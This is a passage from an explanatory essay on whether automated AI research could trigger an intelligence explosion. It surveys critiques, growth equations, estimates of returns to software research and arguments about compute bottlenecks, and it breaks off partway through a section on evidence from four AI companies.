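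Thorstad also challenged believers to name a plausible measure of ability that has grown exponentially. METR's time horizon, published after his paper, is one, but nobody knows whether AI that can do tasks twice as long is twice as good at designing AI.

Thorstad has a stronger reply to Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers observed that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person seems fairly small, yet it allowed Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example, from a time when computing was new and easy discoveries were plentiful. The example is also about a talent for design, and some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent without that talent. And it isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, so the example doesn't show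 one generation of designers producing a better one.

A defender of Chalmers can say that the thesis only has to hold for a limited number of generations and can be about design ability alone. These replies save the thesis from refutation but leave it without evidence. Thorstad called the growth assumptions "implausible" in his 2022 working paper and "undersupported" in the published version, and the second word fits his arguments better.

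### One mind or a whole economy

Good and Chalmers both describe one machine designing the next. Magnus Vinding objects in *When Machines Improve Machines* that even now no single mind designs technology. People build each new tool with an enormous collection of existing tools, many already superhuman at calculation or simulation.

Vinding borrows the software engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which designs its chips on computers. Better chips help Intel design the next ones, yet its growth slowed as the company became larger. A million times as many AI programmers would soon be waiting for hardware and energy from the rest of the economy. Vinding concludes that asking whether intelligence can explode is basically asking whether the economy can.

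In a longer critique, Vinding imagines everyone waking up tomorrow with an IQ of 200. Their cars would be no faster and their power stations no more efficient. Many machines already reach 15 to 40 per cent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so even brilliant engineers couldn't double their efficiency more than a couple of times.

Intel's feedback loop is too weak to explode because faster chips help with only part of the company's work. *Superintelligence 6* works through a similar case at Google. If employees spend 0.5 per cent of their time on web searches and search becomes 10 per cent faster, Google makes its next improvement only 1.0005 times as fast. AI that did nearly all AI research would be past Bostrom's crossover, and almost every improvement would feed back into the research.

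The argument also doesn't need a single mind. Ord's paper for Forethought models a growing workforce, with AI labour equal to the available compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Ord warns that this models an explosion in the amount of labour rather than in intelligence, though he thinks it may be a lower bound, since the workforce could also try to make its members smarter. This answers Vinding's point about single minds, but his point about hardware and energy still stands. How soon they would run short depends on supplies.

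### Whether skill at AI research spreads to other work

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) grants for the sake of argument that AI will fully automate AI research, but denies that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Reed argues that AI sealed in a data centre could keep raising its own test scores and seem to approach superintelligence while getting little better at anything outside.

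Reed's premise is that nobody gets good at most things without practice. AI is good at programming because the internet is full of actual programs. For most other work, the internet has only descriptions and advice, so training AI on it is like teaching a chess program from commentary instead of games. Companies now fill these gaps one at a time. According to Mechanize, a firm that builds practice tasks for AI, an engineer may spend a week building a task that fixes a single weakness in a model.

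Reed expects three replies. The first is that future AI will learn from far less data. He answers that for many tasks the relevant data doesn't exist. The second is that AI could practise in simulations. He answers that the AI couldn't tell whether a simulation of, say, running for president was accurate, and that markets and elections depend on preferences people reveal only by acting. The third is that AI could invent a way to learn on the job at least as well as people do. Reed doubts that it could tell good methods from bad ones without a wide range of real problems to test them on.

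Chalmers had already described this kind of obstacle in 2010, and his answer is still the best one. A system that is skilled at designing AI doesn't have to be good at medicine or management itself, as long as it can build other systems that are. A better learning method would make this possible, and researchers could test one without trying it across the whole economy. They could keep certain games, programming languages and branches of science out of training, then measure how fast the AI learns them.

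Such tests would miss much of what concerns Reed, including how voters, customers or enemy soldiers react. His argument is strongest for work that depends on such reactions and weakest for mathematics, where a computer can check the answers inside the data centre, so AI's recent proofs don't refute him. He expects superintelligence to come through years of use in real businesses, or through AI companies recreating parts of the economy themselves, which would be slow and expensive. If he is right, AI research could accelerate sharply while most other abilities lagged behind.

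### What only measurement can settle

Parts of the argument are true by definition: designing machines is an intellectual activity, enough proportionate gains will add up to any level, and improvement equals effort divided by difficulty. These claims don't establish that an intelligence explosion will happen.

Researchers can measure whether AI matches people at AI research, for example by giving both the same unsolved research problems. If AI surpasses people at this work, it can almost by definition make better AI. If it only equals them, researchers have to find out whether their methods can still be improved.

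The premise about proportionate gains is entirely empirical, so a definition can't settle it. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, calls the key issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more ability comes from putting gains in ability back into research. Good made general ability part of his definition, but for real systems we also need to measure whether AI gets better at work nobody trained it to do as it gets better at AI research.

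The premise that nothing stops the process early depends partly on supplies of chips, energy and data, which people can measure. It also depends on whether companies and governments decide to stop, which no measurement of AI will settle.

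## When self-improvement speeds up and when it fades: the mathematics

In the simplest models, a single number determines whether gains in AI research grow or shrink. Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of AI work a company gets from a fixed stock of chips. If AI helps to write the next generation of software, a higher A may help the company raise A further. Economists usually write this relationship as a power law:

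growth of A per month = k × A^p

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent p measures how much each software improvement helps produce the next, after allowing for good ideas becoming harder to find.

### Slower than exponential, exponential and runaway growth

When p is 0, better software doesn't speed up further progress, so A rises by the same amount every month. When p is 0.5, doubling A makes the monthly gain only about 1.4 times as large, so the percentage growth rate falls. When p is exactly 1, doubling A doubles the monthly gain, so growth is exponential. When p is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising and A has a mathematical singularity.

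Each doubling takes 2^(1 − p) times as long as the one before, so it takes half as long at p = 2 and twice as long at p = 0.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined that computers do all the research, so the rate at which knowledge grows is proportional to the world's computing power. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is only exponential. But if the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, total computing power grows as the square of knowledge, and the model has a singularity. Moravec was surprised that so little was needed to produce one, because he had expected growth in this case to be tame.

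A sequel, Moravec's *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), covers the exponents in between. Any p above 1 gives a singularity, but it comes later as p approaches 1. If software initially grows by 100 per cent a year, the singularity comes after one year at p = 2, after ten years at p = 1.1 and after a century at p = 1.01. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, concluded that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. That is true in the long run, but at p = 1.01 growth would look nearly exponential for decades, and something outside the model would probably stop it before the singularity.

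### Crowding among researchers and harder ideas

To estimate p, economists split it into parts that they can study separately. They start from a 1995 model of innovation by the economist Charles Jones:

growth of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for each researcher's productivity. The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. In practice, researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating, so λ is usually lower. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52 per cent.

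The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth that the same staff can achieve by 19 per cent if β = 0.3, and by 41 per cent if β = 0.75. With a constant human staff, any β above 0 makes growth slower than exponential. This matches the record in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady growth has needed ever more research, as Cunningham and colleagues note.

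AI changes the equation because software can supply the labour. Once AI does all the research, the amount of labour is the compute C multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

growth of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If the stock of chips stays fixed, δ × C^λ is a constant, and p = 1 + λ − β. More efficient software adds λ to the exponent because the same chips can run more AI researchers, while the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas subtracts β. Progress therefore runs away if λ is larger than β.

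This is the same condition as returns to research (r) above 1, because r equals λ/β. If research labour keeps doubling at a steady rate, software efficiency doubles λ/β times for each doubling of labour. But p and r are different quantities. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, p is 1.3 and r is 2. Ord's paper for Forethought uses r for the exponent p, so its values of r are not comparable with those from studies of returns to research.

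The derivation assumes that AI does all the research and that adding AI labour helps even without more chips for experiments. Economists disagree about the second assumption.

### How much the exponents matter

Suppose λ is 0.6 and software efficiency first doubles six months after AI takes over the research. The table shows what follows for three values of β.

| β | p | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to a thousandfold gain | Time to a millionfold gain |
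|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 2 | 0.81 times | 28 months | 31 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1 | the same | 5 years | 10 years |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 1.11 times | 8 years | 32 years |

At β = 0.3, the doublings take 6, 4.9, 4, 3.2 months and so on. The total approaches 32 months, which is when the singularity occurs. At β = 0.75, they take 6, 6.7, 7.4 months and so on, so the total grows without limit and there is no singularity.

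Progress in the bottom row fades, but a thousandfold gain in eight years would still transform the industry. The rows are also hard to tell apart at first. The third doubling comes after 15 months in the top row and 20 months in the bottom row, and a change in how researchers measure efficiency could easily hide that gap.

The top row becomes implausible towards the end. Its eleventh doubling takes about three weeks, its twenty-first less than three days and its thirty-first about nine hours. These times get so short because the equation models improvement as continuous, with every gain helping the next one immediately. A real company has to finish a better system and put it to work before it can help.

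### Improvement comes in steps

In August 2026, Ord analysed AI improvement that comes in steps, with each system helping to produce a better one. Each step takes a certain time, the generation time. If that time never falls below a fixed minimum, only finitely many steps fit into any finite period, and since each step adds a finite gain, a mathematical singularity is impossible, however large the gains are.

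A singularity requires generation times to shrink fast enough that their total is finite. If each generation takes half as long as the last, the total is finite, and there is a singularity even if every generation adds only the same fixed amount. If successive generations take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the generation time still shrinks towards zero, but the total grows without limit. There is then no singularity, however fast the gains per generation grow.

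Ord illustrates this with a version of Solomonoff's series in which AI researchers speed up the chips they run on, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years, speed becomes infinite after four years.

In the original model, from *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that computing costs halved every four years when only human researchers were at work. A simple series of halving intervals that started at four years would end after eight, but his equations also include the spending on machines that enlarge the research community. At the spending level in his main example, the "infinity point" comes after about 11 years. It comes after 4.6 years with ten times the spending and after 21.5 with a tenth. He noted that infinities of this kind usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he relied only on the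 result that the research community grows a hundredfold in the 11 years of his main example.

In the 1990s, Yudkowsky posted a version of the four-year series to a futurist mailing list, writing that computing power would go to infinity four years after computer researchers reached human equivalence. Hanson (1996) replied that computing power is not the same as intelligence. Yudkowsky (1998) later described the series as an illustration of positive feedback and not a plausible scenario, partly because nothing justifies assuming that the doublings continue forever.

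Now suppose that designing, making and installing a better system always takes at least three months. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and each later one takes 3 months. After four years, when speed would have become infinite without this minimum, it is 32 times the starting level. After five years it is 512 times, and after ten years more than 500 million times, if nothing else limits it. With a minimum of one year instead of three months, speed after ten years is only 512 times the starting level.

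Ord's result therefore rules out infinity in such cases, but growth can still be fast. Its speed depends on the floor and on how much each generation adds, and the floor differs greatly between kinds of improvement. Ord estimates that replacing the most advanced method of printing chips takes decades, improving pretraining takes months, and improving the software around a finished model can take seconds. The shortest loops are the least promising, because an AI that keeps rewriting the tools around itself while the underlying model stays the same will probably soon run out of useful changes.

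A falling doubling time can hide this floor. If every generation takes six months but each brings more doublings than the last, the average doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays the same. If a company reported only that its doubling times were getting shorter, outsiders couldn't tell whether its generations were also getting shorter or each was just bringing more doublings.

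If each generation brings the same percentage gain, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Ability first grows exponentially at the pace of human researchers. As AI takes over the research, generation times fall and the growth rate rises. Once generation times can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Eventually ability levels off, perhaps because of the limits of silicon chips or of neural networks, or because the training data lack information that some skills need. That ceiling could be well below the greatest intelligence physics allows.

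Ord points out that automated research would still be dangerous if it sped up progress by a constant factor of ten, with no further acceleration. Safety researchers and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

### Why a measurement today leaves the outcome open

Measuring p once would settle whether growth leads to a singularity only if growth always followed a power law, which is an assumption. Moravec and Ord both give the example of growth roughly proportional to A × log A. This is faster than exponential, with each doubling quicker than the last, but A never becomes infinite in finite time. Similarly, if monthly growth rises from 10 per cent to 20, then 30, and so on, progress accelerates forever without a singularity.

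More generally, Ord shows that whether A becomes infinite depends on the whole path ahead, because later returns can offset high or low returns now. A measured p above 1 is evidence for an explosion, but the measurement covers only the range of A that researchers have seen. The evidence is weaker still near the borderline. With λ = 0.6, growth runs away if β is 0.58 but fades if β is 0.62, and no measurement of AI research is precise enough to distinguish the two.

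Cunningham and colleagues give two reasons to expect p to change. AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of a system than others, particularly parts where tests can quickly check the result. The parts that AI can't improve then become a bottleneck. Other parts are already near their limits. For example, code that uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. In both cases there could be what they call a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while, with p above 1, and then fades.

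Ord suggests also tracking whether returns are rising or falling, and how much shorter generation times could get. Companies already know their generation times for pretraining and reinforcement learning, and could report them. Those figures would be more informative than another estimate of p from noisy data, because a long minimum generation time limits the pace of improvement even if returns are excellent.

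Measuring progress on a logarithmic scale, like that of chess ratings, can make accelerating growth look steady, but it can't remove a singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. Engineers often measure reliability by the average time between failures. If a system stops failing at a certain kind of task, that average becomes infinite, though the share of tasks it completes only rises to 100 per cent. METR's time horizon is similar. According to Ord, an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on tasks like those in the test, but the system might still be worse than people at learning from a few examples or having original ideas. Software efficiency has the same weakness as a measure, because even unlimited compute may not help an AI learn work whose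 results nobody can score.

### When AI does only part of the research

The condition that r must exceed 1 applies once AI does all the research. For the period before that, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress in AI would keep accelerating if human staff and compute stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and it occurs if

r × (response of research effort to AI ability) × (response of AI ability to software efficiency) > 1

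Each response is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a one per cent change in the other. The product of the responses is the further percentage improvement that a one per cent improvement produces after one trip round the loop.

They made a rough estimate with data available in September 2026. They set r at 1 because software efficiency and the inputs to research had both been roughly tripling each year. They measured AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Judging by past models, making software 2.7 times as efficient raises the score by about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent. One point is roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

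Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8. In a survey, the company's engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over the 16 points, that is an increase of 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is probably too high. Research effort also rises by less than engineers' productivity, because research needs compute as well. Both reasons suggest that the true increase was less than 9 per cent per point.

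However, the average could hide a recent rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last 8 of those 16 points, each point would have been worth 19 per cent, enough to pass the threshold. So the estimate is decent evidence that the loop was too weak over the full period, but poor evidence of its strength at the end. Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

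### Feedback through chips and money

AI can improve more than software. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which progress in one field of research helps the others and higher output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

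A simplified version shows how the loops add up. The supply of AI labour depends on the number of chips, the performance of each chip and the efficiency of the software. Suppose this supply rises by 1 per cent, and AI does a share f of the research in some field. Research effort in that field rises by about f per cent, and its technology eventually improves by f × r per cent. Better software and better chips both increase the supply of AI labour again, so growth is explosive if

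(f × r for software) + (f × r for hardware) + (the rest of the economy's contribution) > 1

The thresholds in the paper fit this formula. If AI automates only hardware research, growth becomes explosive once AI does 20 per cent of that research. This implies an r of 5 for hardware, since 0.2 × 5 = 1. Software research alone is on the borderline even when AI does all of it, which implies an r of 1. If AI automates the same share of both, the condition is f × (5 + 1) > 1, so the threshold is one-sixth, or about 17 per cent. If it automates the same share of everything, the threshold is 13 per cent. The total strength must then be about 7.7, so the rest of the economy adds about 1.7.

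These thresholds are surprisingly low, mainly because of hardware. An r of 5 means chip technology has doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, so automating even a small share of that research has a large effect if the historical returns continue.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, assuming that AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. The simulated economy reached a mathematical singularity within six years. In the simplified formula, software contributes 1, hardware 0.25 and everything else about 0.09, for a total of 1.34. If software's r were lower, the singularity would come later, but the total would stay above 1 as long as r was more than about two-thirds. In their model, bottlenecks don't prevent the singularity if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

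The six-year figure assumes full automation of software research and is not a forecast of when that will happen. It also comes from continuous equations, which don't include Ord's generation time. In this example, hardware supplies most of the margin above 1 but has some of the slowest feedback loops, because a better chip design adds no AI labour until a factory has made the chips. If that delay can't shrink much, growth could still become very fast, but it would take longer than in the simulation and would not reach a singularity.

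## How fast AI software research runs into diminishing returns

Whether software alone can drive an intelligence explosion depends on whether r, the returns to research, is above 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency. Most central estimates of r for AI and related software lie between 0.8 and 2, and most of their error ranges include 1.

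### How researchers estimate r

Estimating r requires data on efficiency gains and the research behind them. Researchers usually measure efficiency gains by how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same score on a test. They measure research by counting papers, authors or staff. If both efficiency and research have grown steadily, r is roughly the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research.

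Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson give a simple example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The median class of algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, so r, the ratio of the two growth rates, was about 4. They advise readers to treat that figure with great caution.

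The same arithmetic gives very different values of r for the whole economy and for chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showing that the number of American researchers grew 100-fold in seven decades, which is between six and seven doublings. At 2 per cent growth a year, output per person doubles twice in that time, so r is about 0.3. For chips, research rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, or just over four doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times. That makes r about 5, but this figure counts spending on equipment as well as people, and people alone would have achieved less.

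For AI, both records are poor. Developers seldom publish how much compute they used, and models master most tests too quickly to show a long trend. Counts of papers miss ideas from other fields. For example, the residual connections in language models, which let signals skip layers of a network, owe a lot to computer vision research. Counts of company staff leave out university researchers. As Chan and colleagues point out, missing researchers distort r only if their numbers grew at a different rate from those in the count. Academic research probably grew more slowly than company research, so including it would raise r.

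### The estimates

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, studied five kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, a chess program, and gave an r of 0.83, but even there they could not correct for the possibility that progress attracted research as well as resulting from it. They also found that simply dividing one growth rate by the other probably overstates r substantially for chess, which is a reason to distrust the figure of 4 for algorithms in general.

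In 2025 Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI and Parker Whitfill repeated the exercise for three fields of AI, using the number of published papers to measure research. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. All these studies of AI measure how efficiently companies can train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how much compute a finished model needs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) therefore relied mainly on the fall in the compute needed to run models that reach a fixed score on science questions.

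| Software | Source | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess programs | Erdil and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.5–1.1 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | Erdil and colleagues | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles | Erdil and colleagues | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
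| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.3 | 0.7–2.1 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.9 | 1.1–3.2 |
| Running language models | Tadepalli | 1.1 | 0.5–2.5 |

The ranges are 90 per cent intervals, except for the chess and Tadepalli rows, which are 95 per cent.

Tadepalli adds a second condition for an explosion, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough that they don't become a bottleneck. Tadepalli estimates that speed from METR's time horizons and finds a return of 3.45, well above the threshold of 1. Efficiency is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the compute that experiments need.

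Chan and colleagues work out what Ho and Whitfill's figures would mean after full automation. Starting from today's pace, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Besides r, this result depends on λ, the exponent for crowding among researchers. The calculation uses an average λ of 1.4, whereas economists usually put it below 1. With the same r but a λ of 0.6, the tenfold acceleration takes about three years.

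### How much credit belongs to compute

AI researchers were also getting far more compute for their experiments while they made these gains, so Ho and Whitfill tried a second method that counts both staff and compute. At OpenAI after 2022, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the software behind language models became roughly three times as efficient each year. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight, matching its estimated share of the research budget. With that weighting, total research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, so r is just under 1.

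In a software-only explosion, only labour can increase. If labour has a third of the weight in research input, doubling it raises the total by 26 per cent. The effective r is then a third of the original, which gives 0.63 for language models and 0.42 for computer vision. With this adjustment, all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall below 1, the threshold for accelerating progress. Their guesses for compute's share of the budget run from 59 to 75 per cent, so the original r would have to exceed about 2.4 at the low end of that range and 4 at the high end for progress to accelerate.

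This threefold cut is the most important number in the dispute, and it comes from company budgets, not from tests of what researchers can do with less compute. It is right if companies split their money efficiently between labour and compute, and if compute's share stays the same when AI labour becomes abundant. If labour can replace experiments more easily than a constant share implies, the cut is too large. If some experiments are indispensable, even a high r won't produce an explosion.

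Eth and Davidson start from a higher estimate of r, about 1 to 4, because the usual measures omit improvements made after pretraining and most new abilities. They too adjust for a fixed supply of chips, which lowers their estimate to between 0.5 and 2.

Davidson and Tom Houlden make a similar adjustment in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start with 1.4, the estimate for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields smarter models, which they think are worth more than extra copies of old ones. Improvements after pretraining raise it to 4. They then cut it to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing, and to 1.7 because researchers no longer get the easy gains that come with each new size of data centre. Finally, they lower it to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030.

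An error in any step of this chain carries through to the final estimate of r. Without the doubling for smarter models, which is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, r would be about 0.6 instead of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden also take off only a quarter for experiments, arguing that the most useful ones are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies have never been able to run more of those as their compute grew. With Ho and Whitfill's threefold cut, r would be about 0.5. An r of 1.2 is therefore a reasonable guess, but an equally careful person could arrive at half of it.

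### Where the efficiency gains come from

Every estimate so far attributes measured efficiency gains to research. Epoch AI questions this in a 2026 essay in its newsletter. Its best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold. At that rate, software would have become a million times as efficient in the almost six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models have fairly similar designs.

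Better data explains part of the gain. Companies once trained models on raw web pages and now use filtered text, much of it written by other models. A small model can also learn from a larger one's answers. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's abilities with about 3 per cent of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model.

The other explanation is that some innovations work better at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with a small training budget and 26 times as efficient with a budget 30 times larger. A company that adopted the transformer and then only bought more chips would therefore seem to make software progress every year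 without any new ideas.

According to Tadepalli's account of these experiments, efficiency rose 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes that depend on scale contributed a factor of 2,700, and the remaining factor of 2.6 amounts to about 9 per cent a year.

The finding could raise or lower r. Most older estimates assumed that software improved threefold a year. If the true figure is tenfold, dividing it by the growth in company staff gives an r of about 2.7. But if only the gains that don't depend on scale would continue with a fixed number of chips, the same division gives about 0.1.

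The lower figure is too pessimistic to take literally. Gundlach and colleagues trained only small models and extrapolated to budgets about 100,000 times larger. They did not measure improvements made after pretraining, and they took their estimate of the gains from better data from earlier studies. In the year before the Epoch AI essay, models improved without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale. If AI can keep improving data and practice tasks using the same chips, those gains could continue during a software explosion. The essay concludes that an explosion is less likely than its author had thought, but still possible.

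### What a given r would mean for the pace

Eth and Davidson work through an example in which software first doubles in efficiency a month after full automation. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. Software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year, which they consider roughly comparable to recent AI progress from all sources. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and the fifth takes less than five days.

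Davidson and Houlden built a fuller simulation. It begins when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI researchers thinking 30 times as fast, and it holds compute fixed. The results depend mainly on three parameters:

- the initial speed-up in software progress, from 2-fold to 32-fold, with a median of 8
- r, from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2
- the distance to the limits of software, from 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace

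In the model, r falls steadily as software approaches its limits, so even a run that accelerates at first eventually slows down. At the median settings, r drops below 1 about a sixth of the way to those limits.

Davidson and Houlden drew values at random from these ranges. In about 60 per cent of runs, AI made more than three years of progress within one year, and in about 20 per cent it made more than ten. They define a year of progress as AI's combined gains from software and compute in a typical recent year.

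They think thirty years of progress in one year is out of reach without a new paradigm. Recent progress has raised effective compute about tenfold a year, so thirty years would mean thirty tenfold gains, and they expect software to reach its limits after 16 at most. That upper limit is largely guesswork, based on an estimate of how efficiently people learn compared with the first automated researcher and a guess at how much better than a person any learner could be.

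The paper's equations show how much depends on r. In this table, every other parameter stays at its median:

| Starting r | Progress in the first year | Time to make three years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | about 10 years' worth | 3 months |
| 1.2 | about 4 years' worth | 7 to 8 months |
| 0.6 | about 1.5 years' worth | 12 years |

In the last row, the initial speed-up still makes AI progress faster than usual in the first year. Progress then becomes slower than it is today, because new chips no longer contribute to it. In reality, companies would keep buying chips, so this slowdown would be milder.

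The headline figure of 60 per cent mostly reflects the range chosen for r, which already puts a 58 per cent chance on r being above 1. The simulation usefully shows what follows from a given r, but it adds no evidence about the actual value of r.

### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill concluded that analysts had learned most of what they could from historical records and would now learn more from experiments. They proposed retraining models with old and new data to find out how much progress comes from data. They also proposed testing whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets to compare how much each team improves the software.

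The work by Gundlach and colleagues is close to the second proposal, but they had too little compute to train large models. Epoch AI's essay calls for similar tests at larger scale that also cover data and later training.

The trial with random budgets would give the most direct evidence on the threefold cut. AI researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* guessed that having a tenth of the compute would slow them by 40 per cent. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, the slowdown would be nearly 80 per cent, before any allowance for crowding. In September 2026 Chan and colleagues still described the evidence on compute as mixed and asked for more data.

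AI companies could provide some of the missing evidence without running experiments. Tadepalli calculates that knowing how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in the model, more than all the other inputs together. Companies can measure this on their own AI models. They also know how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI labour, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making them report that split.

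## Whether chips, data or experiments would hold back automated research

The threefold cut to r assumes that extra researchers can always make up for a shortage of chips, though it takes more and more of them to replace each chip. Many critics of a software-only explosion doubt that they always can. Machine learning researchers seldom know whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it, and training takes compute. If a company hired a million AI researchers and bought no more chips, most of them would spend their time waiting to run experiments.

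A figure of one million AI workers may be too low. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion word fragments a day. In one test of AI research tasks, models produced about half a million fragments in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million AI workers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that AI systems capable of expert research would cost about as much to run as current models.

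### How far extra labour can go with fixed compute

Economists describe how one input replaces another with a constant-elasticity production function. Applied to AI research, it is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute for experiments and L is research labour, with today's level of each set to 1. The weight α is compute's share. The exponent ρ (rho) measures how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the one used for the threefold cut, in which more labour always helps. When ρ is below 0, a fixed amount of one input limits Y, however much the other grows.

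Tom Davidson works through an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He gives labour and compute equal weights, holds compute at 1 and sets ρ, which measures how easily labour can replace compute, to −0.2. The pace of progress is then (0.5L^−0.2 + 0.5)^−5, where L is labour and both L and the pace are 1 today. As labour grows, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero and the sum in the brackets falls from 1 towards 0.5. Since 0.5^−5 is 32, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could not make progress more than 32 times as fast as today under these assumptions.

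If ρ is −0.4, the outer exponent is −2.5 and the ceiling drops to 5.7. The −0.4 figure comes from a study of American factories, and researchers at Epoch AI used it to argue that a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. The table gives the pace of progress for several values of ρ, with equal weights and fixed compute.

| ρ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
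|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Davidson reports that economists' estimates for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. Once progress reaches the ceiling, extra labour can no longer offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so the pace falls again unless the company buys more chips. More chips raise the ceiling in proportion, so tripling the company's compute would raise a ceiling of 32 to 96.

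The weight on compute matters about as much as ρ. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of research budgets. Using that share as the weight gives a ceiling of 7.6 at ρ = −0.2. Davidson considers any ceiling below 10 implausible, so if he used their weight, he would need a ρ above about −0.18.

### Evidence from four AI companies

Factories are a poor guide to AI research, so *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) instead uses data on staff, wages, compute and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

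Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, a company that minimises its costs will raise its compute per researcher by σ per cent, where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, equal to 1/(1 − ρ). Labour can replace compute without limit if σ is above 1, but only up to a limit if σ is below 1.

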